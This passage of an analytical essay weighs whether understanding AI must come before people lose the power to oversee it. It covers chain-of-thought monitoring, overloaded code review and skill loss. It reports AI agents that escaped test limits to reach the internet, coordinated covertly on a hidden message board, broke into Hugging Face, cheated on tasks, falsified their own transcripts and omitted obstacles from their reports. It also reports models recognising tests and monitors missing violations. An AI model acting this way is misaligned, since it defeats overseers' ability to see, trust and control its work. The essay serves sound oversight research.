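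But Korbak, who had since worked at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried by the trend of decreasing CoT monitorability", Transformer reports.

### When the text helps an investigator

The Hugging Face break-in shows that overseers would lose useful evidence if they could no longer read models' reasoning. The agents' chains of thought gave investigators part of the flight recorder that Schliesser thought language models lacked. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led one of the outside investigations, said that not having them would have greatly hampered the work. A log of commands can show that an agent entered a server, but it is much harder to work out why from the commands alone.

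Outsiders usually depend on the developer for this record. Many see only a summary of the reasoning, and the UK institute found that up to 80% of Astra's summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), the legal scholar Christoph Winter argues that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability. Without these records, a court would find it harder to establish what a company could have known.

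However, a monitor can miss more violations when it also reads a model's reasoning. In a security simulation that Exame describes, the UK institute had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it had only a log of actions, and 51% when it also had the full chain of thought. OpenAI has not published the number of cases or explained the result, so it would be unwise to generalise from it. The reasoning may have made suspicious actions seem innocent, or the two models, which come from the same family, may overlook the same problems.

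Exame also cites experiments in which the reasoning exposed problems that a monitor missed when it saw only actions. It would be sensible to have one monitor judge the actions alone and another read the reasoning, and to investigate if either raises an alarm. The second monitor could then add detections but could not cancel any made by the first. This would produce more false alarms, which are already a problem when real misbehaviour is rare.

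### Why this understanding can shrink

Developers had models write out a chain of thought because they wanted better answers, and writing was the easiest way to get long reasoning out of a transformer. Overseers' ability to read that reasoning was largely a by-product, and changes made for reasons unrelated to oversight can remove it.

Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models which predict text better before any specialised training can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Some architectural changes also increase this silent reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, although the March study found that reinforcement learning reduced it. They used silent reasoning and control as imperfect stand-ins for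 monitorability, and greater control does not prove an intention to deceive. Even so, they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. If ordinary progress in prediction is one of the causes, developers can lose monitorability without being careless.

Architecture is the clearest example of a design choice that affects how much of its reasoning a model writes down. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses a "looped" transformer, which sends activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token. With four loops, a model with 100 layers could perform 400 dependent steps per token, so a calculation of 1,000 steps would take three passes instead of ten. Pachocki called the original report "confused", according to Infobae, but gave no details. Several safety researchers told Fortune that they worried less about Astra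 than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further.

Overseers can lose understanding they already have. In this respect, they knew less about GPT-6 Astra than about the model it replaced, even as interpretability tools improved. This changes the main argument, since Bailey treats understanding as something people do not yet have and must reach before a deadline. Overseers also cannot solve the problem permanently, because evidence that was good enough to approve one model may not exist for the next. This is a reason to protect the sources of understanding that exist now, which may be easier than inventing new ones.

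Some of the loss may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought c for being informative about the model's own output y. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which reading c reduces uncertainty about y:

I(c; y) = H(y) − H(y | c)

If a model is equally likely to give a safe or an unsafe answer, the uncertainty H(y) is 1 bit. If someone reading the reasoning can correctly predict 90% of the safe answers and 90% of the unsafe ones, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning has provided about 0.53 bits of information. The method needs no monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor through earlier training, and the reasoning became easier to monitor in all three.

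The result is promising, but a false justification can predict an answer as well as the true reason does. A reader who sees "Her income is too low, so I will reject her" can predict the bank model's decision, even if the real reason was her postcode. The training also affects a model's tendency to write out its reasoning, but it cannot restore its need to do so, because a model that can solve a problem without writing will still be able to afterwards.

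A simpler remedy is to spend more on computing power to keep reasoning readable. OpenAI found in its earlier tests that a smaller model reasoning at length could match a larger one reasoning briefly and was easier to monitor, but used more computing power. A company that answers millions of requests a day has a strong incentive to choose the cheaper option, especially if its competitors do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the 2025 paper, has therefore urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. He told Pachocki that even if OpenAI goes no further towards unreadable reasoning, "others might".

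## How people lose the ability to intervene

People who can no longer read a model's reasoning may still be able to shut it down. Bailey assumes they are losing this power too, because of nested systems and the speed of decisions. Other writers add the volume of work that AI systems produce, AI systems that build other AI systems, private communication between agents, the loss of human skill, and dependence so deep that switching a system off would be too disruptive. Understanding the models better would help a lot with some of these causes but not at all with others.

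### Horvitz and West on the narrowing window

The most prominent recent statement of the premise is *A narrowing window to understand AI*, an editorial by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, which Science published on 4 June 2026. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up*, they want people to keep enough insight for meaningful oversight, without having to understand every parameter, and they think even partial understanding is useful if it exposes a risk before the risk is too deeply embedded to undo.

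The editorial distinguishes operational, interactional and behavioural opacity. Operational opacity arises when AI systems design and refine other AI systems "through recursive cycles that can outpace human understanding". People can see that the new system scores higher but find it harder to say why. Interactional opacity arises when agents communicate with one another and drift away from the language and reasoning that people use, so that only the agents can follow their exchanges. Behavioural opacity presumably covers the editorial's warning that a model aware of being evaluated may give the responses its evaluators expect. An experiment by peralice with Claude Fable 5.2 has already illustrated this.

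Most of the remedies Horvitz and West propose aim to make AI easier to understand. They say AI systems that contribute to their own development should produce explanations and supporting information that people can examine. Researchers should study groups of interacting agents and encourage the agents to communicate in ways people can follow, and testers should supplement benchmarks with tests in conditions closer to real use. The systems' explanations need to be treated with some caution, since Claude gave a clear but false explanation of how it added 36 and 59.

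The editorial also raises the concern that "we will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". Explanations would not solve this, because people who have lost interest will not read them. Horvitz and West fear that people will come to depend on systems they "can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide" (quoted in Pettersen, 2026, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*). People can understand a system without being able to guide it. A hospital, for example, might understand its scheduling software perfectly and still be unable to run a ward without it.

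### Speed and volume

Speed is the simplest cause. If a self-driving car has half a second to react to a child in the road, the passenger cannot step in, however well she understands the car's neural network. Understanding could help engineers earlier, when they choose a speed limit for the car or design an automatic brake. But these restrictions work even when nobody can explain the particular decision they prevent.

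Volume is different because each decision may leave plenty of time for a person to look at it, while all of them together do not. Suppose that a company runs 1,000 agents, each taking 60 actions an hour, and employs 100 reviewers who can each check 30 actions an hour. The share they check is

(100 × 30) / (1,000 × 60) = 3,000 / 60,000 = 5%

The company would need 2,000 reviewers, or two for every agent, to check everything. It could instead require a person to approve each action before the agent takes it, but the agents would then work at a twentieth of their speed. A company that bought the agents to save time is unlikely to accept that, particularly if its competitors don't.

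Better understanding raises coverage only a little. A tool that explained each action well enough to halve review time would raise it from 5% to 10%. The tool would help more if it could identify which 3,000 actions deserve attention, as a probe or a monitor of written reasoning might, though false alarms would take up much of the reviewers' time. Random checks are good at catching repeated misbehavior. If an agent misbehaves 20 times, reviewers have a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of seeing at least one instance. But they have only a 5% chance of seeing a single disastrous action, and they may see it after the damage is done.

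### What happened to code review at one company

The best measurements of this problem so far come from programming. Software teams normally submit each change as a "pull request", which a colleague can read and comment on before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

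By the tenth month, the company was approaching its target and labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
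| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that people approved without writing anything stayed at about half. The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved silently roughly doubled.

The percentages don't account for the growth in the number of pull requests. If both are measured from about the same date, then for every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review and 39 had a human review with comments. By April 2026, the 100 had become 310, of which about 99 had no human review and 65 had one with comments. People were therefore examining more code than before, but the amount entering the product without human review had grown about ninefold.

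This did no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss many defects, outages and later maintenance problems. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so its experience may be more extreme than that of most companies.

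Nobody knows exactly how a language model arrives at a line of Python, but any competent programmer can read the line. The company's developers stopped reading much of the code because there was too much of it and a machine was available to check it, not because the model was opaque. Making the model understandable would not have given them more time to read the code.

Developers elsewhere describe the same pressure in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). They report larger and more numerous pull requests, authors who take too little care over what they submit, and fatigue that leads to shallow or skipped reviews. Some firms skip human review as a matter of policy. The paper quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

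A firm that adopts such a policy may still be able to intervene. It can test the finished program, watch how it behaves and restore an earlier version, which is the kind of oversight Kroll recommends. But its staff may gradually become less able to do this, because reviewing code is also how programmers learn what is in it.

AI systems that build AI systems make the problem worse. An unnoticed mistake in the code that trains the next model can change what that model learns to do, and so affect more than one product. Better interpretability would help more here than with ordinary software, because developers could examine the resulting model for signs of the mistake. But they would have only partly followed the process that produced it, and the methods for examining it are the unreliable ones that *AuditBench* tested.

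### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of the premise because people actually failed to stop AI agents in time, and several organisations have documented it. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Had reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed at around this time |
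| 26–27 June | Took control of an internal server | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found signs of the intrusion and took the server offline |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
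| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the breach |
| 19 July | | OpenAI detected suspicious activity |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected it to the breach, told Hugging Face and began containment |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role |

OpenAI detected the activity eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began and disclosed it two days later. But 54 days had passed since the end of May, when one of its teams saw agents using the internet against the rules. Machine speed can explain very little of that delay.

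Judging was the first of the four steps of oversight to fail. On 27 June, the responders traced an alarm to agents that were using a server as an improvised message board and as a route into other parts of the network. They did not think this behaviour was serious enough to stop the test. After the outage in July, the leaders of incident response still did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI fixed the faults it had found and restarted the tests two days after the outage.

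The next step to fail was seeing what the agents were doing. Between 8 and 19 July, they reached the internet, attacked another company and used its credentials, and nobody at OpenAI noticed. The third step, stopping the agents, seems to have worked whenever people tried it. People shut down the server the same day they investigated its failure, and nothing in the chronology suggests that the agents could have prevented OpenAI from ending the test on 27 June.

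The record on answerability is mixed. OpenAI published a detailed account and let in outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, who took no payment. But OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but a court or regulator would not normally have to consider whether the company under investigation would invite it back.

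### Missing monitoring or unreadable internals

The evidence points mainly to a lack of monitoring. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. It left them out of these tests to measure what the models could do without restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

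No one needed to decode the network to see that something was wrong. One of the first notes that an agent left for others, on 12 May, read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Some later agents that came across the message board wrote with obvious excitement in their chains of thought that they had found other agents. A person who read a few of these passages in June would have learned more than from any current scan of the model's activations. OpenAI now plans to monitor such reasoning more.

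The most dramatic loss of control on record happened at a company that had full access to its models, readable evidence and the means to stop the test. But it had no one with both the job of putting the evidence together and the authority to act on it. This is a serious problem for the claim that understanding must come first.

Understanding the models could still have helped. If OpenAI had known that they were inclined to pool their efforts and cheat, it might have built a more secure test. Understanding why they did so would now help prevent a repeat. Logs show what the agents did, but The Decoder, reporting METR's call for independent root-cause investigations, lists questions that go further: whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the planned countermeasures address its causes. According to OpenAI's report, developers trained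 the research model that drove the attack during the weeks when agents had a message board and unintended internet access, so it may have learned during training that both were useful. To establish this, researchers would probably have to repeat the training without the message board and internet access, or find traces of the habit inside the model.

### Communication between agents

The message board is also the best evidence so far about interactional opacity. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents developed their own terms and conventions. For instance, they called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen the answer to its task in a way that it thought would disqualify it. Messages such as HOLD and VETO helped them avoid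 working against each other.

Outsiders could learn this vocabulary, so the agents had not drifted very far from human language. Their organisation was harder to foresee. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the rest. Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

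A complete explanation of one agent would therefore not have explained the group, just as a full account of one trader's mind does not explain a stock market crash. Researchers would have had to test many copies together. However, people can often deal with this cause without understanding it, by giving agents no means of communicating unless they need to. Where agents do need to communicate, OpenAI regards the communication as harmless in itself but a potential source of risk, and somebody has to read it.

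Reviewing what AI agents have done takes time. For METR's investigation, three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Reading every message on the board at one minute each would have taken them about 1,170 hours, but three people working eight hours a day for six days have only 144. They also had around 1,300 extremely long transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits on the analysis.

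They still reconstructed the sequence of events, the agents' main projects and many of the agents' reasons for taking part. But METR also found that agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. If agents get better at this, investigators will not be able to assume that logs are accurate, and evidence from a model's internals would become more valuable as a check on them.

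Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. It's hard to dispute that the attack was a major warning. Her suggestion that it might be the last is a prediction that future failures will be either well hidden or too serious to recover from, and the breach isn't enough evidence to show whether that's true.

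### The loss of human skill

OpenAI's responders knew how to take a server offline, but people who delegate a task for long enough may lose the skill to judge the result or do the work themselves. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models this loss using two variables, human capability and delegation. The model assumes that people need existing capability to learn, that they learn by practice, and that they forget what they don't use. Calibrated to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, it has a critical threshold beyond which the loss becomes catastrophic.

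A simple equation, which is not the one in their paper, shows how such assumptions can produce a threshold. Let H run from 0 to 1, and let D be the share of the work that people hand to AI:

rate of change of H = aH(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

The first term is learning, which needs both some skill and some practice. The second is forgetting. If learning is five times as strong as forgetting (a = 5b), skill settles at

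H = 1 − D / (5(1 − D))

When half the work is delegated, people keep 80% of their full skill. At 70% they keep 53%, and at 80% only 20%. Above about 83%, skill declines towards zero. Managers could therefore give AI the first half of the work with little sign of trouble, and if they extrapolated from that, they would badly underestimate the skill lost by delegating the last part. Once skill (H) is zero, it stays there even if delegation stops, because both terms contain H. In reality, retired experts, textbooks and other countries could help people start again, so the loss is permanent only if those sources are gone too.

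Acemoglu et al. (2026) reach a similar conclusion about whole societies through a different argument. People who work something out for themselves also add to the general knowledge that others draw on. AI advice tailored to a person's own problem gives them less reason to make that effort. According to a summary by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but with very accurate AI the damage to shared knowledge outweighs the benefits. In their model, general knowledge eventually vanishes if human effort responds strongly enough to incentives and the AI's accuracy passes a threshold, even though everyone continues to get good personal advice.

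These are theoretical results, and the thresholds depend on assumptions that nobody has tested on a whole economy. But they suggest that solving the explainability problem could speed up the loss of skill, because people delegate more to a system they understand and have good reason to trust. An explanation may teach its reader something, but only if the reader still does some of the work. The remedy is practice. Pilots, for example, can be required to fly by hand regularly. Acemoglu et al. favour better ways of pooling human knowledge, which help in every version of their model, and consider rules limiting the precision of AI advice.

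### When withdrawal costs too much

People may have the skill to replace a system and still decide that they cannot afford to. Suppose that a city has let its bus service lapse because everyone travels in self-driving cars, and engineers then find signs of a dangerous fault. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, L the harm it would cause and C the cost of taking the cars off the road. On a simple calculation, the city should withdraw them if

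p × L > C

If the harm would be equivalent to $1 billion and withdrawing the cars costs $10 million, a 1% chance of a real fault is enough to justify withdrawal. If the city has become so dependent on the cars that withdrawal costs $300 million, officials need to be more than 30% sure. Better understanding can help them reach that higher standard of proof, because an investigation of the network might raise the estimated probability of a fault from 5% to 90%, or reduce it to nearly nothing. But it does not lower the cost of withdrawal. A city that had kept some buses would have a lower cost, and so could act on much weaker evidence.

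### RAND's measure of human agency

Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux, researchers at the think tank RAND, tried to measure how close a group is to being unable to reverse its decisions in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members get their way whenever they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. The model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and whether their members are people or AI systems.

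A committee of five that decides by majority provides a small example. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, and there are ten ways to choose three from five. If AI systems take over seats one at a time, the ten coalitions change as follows:

| Seats held by AI | Only people | People and AI | Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
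| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Adding the first AI member removes six of the ten combinations in which people could decide alone. With two AI members, people still have a majority, but they can decide alone only if all three agree. The number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same in this example, so someone who didn't check who belongs to them would miss the change.

Moon and Boudreaux call the process shown in the table "AI enfranchisement." People can also lose power through disenfranchisement, when automation leaves fewer of them making decisions, or through agenda control, when AI systems determine which options they see. Agenda control is the hardest to detect. Five people choosing from a shortlist drawn up by an AI system still hold all ten coalitions, but they cannot choose an option the system left out. To detect this, an auditor would have to ask who can add options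 to the list.

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This is a structural condition, so it does not correspond to any particular percentage of automated decisions. It can also occur without AI. A military junta that decided everything would qualify, as would a committee that required unanimity, because its only decisive coalition is the whole membership. The end state is alarming only in combination with the third measure, when the coalition consists of AI systems or cannot act without them.

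In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to take back power from AI systems. The systems would have to choose to give it back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. Understanding the models would help mainly with the first, since it could reveal in advance whether a system would resist. The other two would remain even if every system behaved well and people fully understood it.

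He suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision one system handles. These are better warning signs than whether a person is present. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a person still approved about two-thirds of the changes, so people nominally belonged to most of the deciding coalitions. But about half of all changes received an approval without comment, and counting coalition members doesn't show whether anyone considered the change before approving it.

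Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation, tailored to areas such as warfare, government and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making. A hospital could test this fairly directly by running one ward for a day without its AI systems and seeing what the staff can no longer do.

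## Whether understanding has to come first

A hospital has time to learn how its AI systems work while it uses them, as long as it can still run its wards without them. Once it can't, it may discover a reason to stop using them and be unable to. A lot therefore depends on whether people will understand AI well enough before they lose the power to intervene. Bailey's conclusion rests on that order, but Bailey doesn't estimate when either will happen. Dario Amodei has published rough dates for something close to both.

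### Amodei's race between two dates

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". His bet on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years puts the scan between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Subtracting one date from the other gives the time people would spend with powerful AI and no dependable scan:

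| | Scan ready in 2030 | Scan ready in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI in 2026 | 4 years | 9 years |
| Powerful AI in 2027 | 3 years | 8 years |

Amodei hoped to narrow this gap with export controls on advanced chips. He believed that effective controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, part of which they could spend on interpretability. Even if they spent two full years on it, a gap of one to seven years would remain by his own dates.

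The dates are uncertain, however, and "as soon as 2026 or 2027" is the early end of a range, so the table is close to a worst case. If powerful AI arrived in 2029 and the scan were ready in 2030, a one-year delay would close the gap.

Anthropic's more modest goal, to detect "most model problems" reliably by 2027, fits the dates better. Whether it would be enough depends on what the method misses. Suppose that a new model has a 10% chance of having an aim that would lead to disaster, and that a scan catches 60% of such aims and never raises a false alarm. If the scan finds nothing, the remaining chance is

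(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.40) ≈ 0.043

or about 4%. The scan has more than halved the risk, which is well worth having, but hardly anyone would call a 4% chance of disaster a solved problem.

Amodei did not claim that interpretability had to be complete. He wrote that the race was not all-or-nothing and that every advance improved the odds. He called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work, and researchers already have some understanding.

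The essay's argument is also circular, because people would need to understand AI to justify taking the time to understand it. In a footnote, Amodei doubted that companies would slow down to address risk even within democracies, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. He thought that truly compelling evidence of danger might just make a slowdown possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. He was instead persuaded by how fast AI had begun to speed up its own development and by the Hugging Face break-in, which people discovered without reading any model's activations.

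### The case for a strict order

The best reason to insist on understanding first is that a loss of control could be permanent. A society that holds back this year can still go ahead next year, when it knows more, but if it goes ahead and loses control for good, what it learns afterward will come too late to help. Keeping the choice open has some value even if the danger turns out to be small.

The closest thing in current policy debates to a strict rule about what must come first is a 2025 letter from the Future of Life Institute, which had over 50,000 signatories according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. As quoted in the EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*, the letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The letter makes safety and control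 the prerequisite, so engineers who could establish both without explaining the network would meet that condition.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further with a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, as described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Under a permanent ban, it would not matter whether understanding came first, because making AI understandable would not lift the ban.

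Amodei rejects a ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he instead promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of how Anthropic would learn this. The complaint is fair and strengthens the case for strict order, because a company can keep such a promise only if it can recognise when its systems have become unsafe.

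### The case against waiting

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that researchers learn much of what they know about AI from existing systems. He thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to solve alignment, he says, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

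He probably underestimates how much researchers can learn from small, simple systems. They used tiny networks to learn how features come to overlap, and an agent that could only run and jump to learn that a correct reward can produce the wrong goal. But some discoveries needed capable models. Nobody could have studied how agents recognise tests, or how hundreds of them divide up an attack, before agents could do these things.

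The argument also supports building systems more than releasing them. A developer can study a model's activations without selling access to it. Some evidence comes only from ordinary use, such as the records that OpenAI's researchers compared with their tests, but a small release could supply much of it. Building a system can also be unsafe even if nobody has released it, as Hugging Face's experience shows.

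Delay also harms people who would have benefited from AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a year's delay would lead to many preventable deaths.

Stopping technological progress also has dangers. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a piece of business commentary, cites the paper *Existential Risk and Growth*, which says that stagnation is safe only if current technology poses no existential risk. 2PM concludes that freezing progress "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe". With a constant yearly risk h, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − h)ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. If h is 0.1%, the risk is about 10% over a century but only 0.1% over one year. The argument is therefore strong against stopping forever but gives little reason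 not to wait a year or two. It also assumes that more advanced technology would remove the danger.

The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) points out that people are still around three years after the 2023 letter. That is true, but a good record with weaker systems is weak evidence about stronger ones.

### A rule for deciding how long to wait

Both sides are making claims about quantities, so it helps to write the comparison down. Let p₀ be the probability of an irrecoverable failure without a delay, p₁ the probability with one, L the loss if it happens and C the cost of the delay. The delay is worth taking if

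(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an irrecoverable failure would cost the equivalent of $500 trillion, that a year's delay costs $2 trillion in lost benefits, and that the probability of failure without a delay is 5%. The year is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability by more than 2/500, or 0.4 percentage points. Whether it does depends on what people do with the year:

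| What happens during the year | Probability of failure afterwards | Expected loss avoided | Worth $2 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research makes good progress | 4% | $5 trillion | Yes |
| Companies mostly waste the time | 4.8% | $1 trillion | No |
| A less careful rival takes the lead | 5.5% | −$2.5 trillion | No |

If L were three times as large, the delay in the second row would also be worth accepting, because the avoided loss would rise to $3 trillion. In the third row, a larger L makes the delay look worse. People who believe that human extinction would be an enormous loss can therefore disagree about a pause if they disagree about who would be ahead when it ended.

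Some would object that no sum of money can stand for the end of human control, and would treat L as infinite. A delay would then be worth any cost if it lowered the probability of losing control at all, and forbidden if it raised that probability at all. This still wouldn't settle whether to delay, because the change in probability may be too small for anyone to estimate its direction.

The rule can also be used to work out how long people should wait. Suppose each year of research removes a fifth of the remaining risk. Starting from 5%, the probability of disaster falls to 4%, 3.2%, 2.6%, 2.0% and 1.6% over five years. The fifth year lowers it by about 0.41 percentage points, just enough to justify the delay, but a sixth would lower it by only 0.33. On these assumptions, people should wait five years and then go ahead with a 1.6% risk of disaster. That is far longer than any company has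 proposed waiting, but people would still be going ahead well short of full understanding.

Nobody knows the real numbers, but under the rule the question is how much risk the next year of work would remove, rather than whether understanding must be complete. The answer depends a lot on how people get the time for that work.

### Slowing development

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if this ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The statement, quoted in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that society may need "the option to buy time" and that companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure.

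Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company might prefer that all of them slow down rather than all race, but each gains an advantage by racing whatever the others do. A promise to slow down is therefore worth little unless rivals can check that the company is keeping it.

In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps to address this. Companies would admit outside evaluators, firms in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then seek agreement with countries such as China. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. That is about as much time as he once hoped to get from export controls, and it still would not close the gap between his two dates. But he now claims only that the time could greatly reduce the risk,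 which is the right kind of claim for the decision rule. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he would use the time for alignment, interpretability, testing and more careful operations.

A year or two is a long delay in this industry. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A slowdown in the United States alone could use up the whole lead, and if the new leader is less careful, the result is the third row of the table. Amodei therefore combines pacing with export controls and diplomacy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The two governments have since set up a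 hotline for reporting AI incidents, but this is far from an agreement on speed. DigiconAsia's *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?* reports that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic also expect verification to be harder than in traditional arms control.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to AI companies setting the pace of AI development at all. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing development. A leading company has an obvious interest in rules that hold back its rivals. That is a good reason to have somebody else write and enforce the rules, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

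### What the companies have paused

Companies have in fact slowed down, which in 2025 Amodei thought nearly impossible. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It stopped again in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. It also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November. By the end of that month, the position was:

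| Company | What it held back | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October, with no internet access during frontier training |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled, with GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Delayed from November to January, or later if safety work falls short |
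| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Paused |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in research on its successors | Barred for 14 days after training |

The details of OpenAI's restart come from NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, and the details of Anthropic's measures come from CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

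These pauses are short, since six weeks is about 4% of the smallest gap in the race Amodei describes. He calls the delay substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and it is substantial by that measure.

It is less clear that the pauses have improved anyone's understanding of the models, since a pause can make a laboratory more secure while its next model becomes harder to understand. OpenAI's restart depended mainly on better containment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1, which included how the model told users about its work. Yet the system card for GPT-6.2, quoted by thezvi, reports that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising tests, and it is the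 first model OpenAI has released outside the company that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

### Limits that wait for understanding

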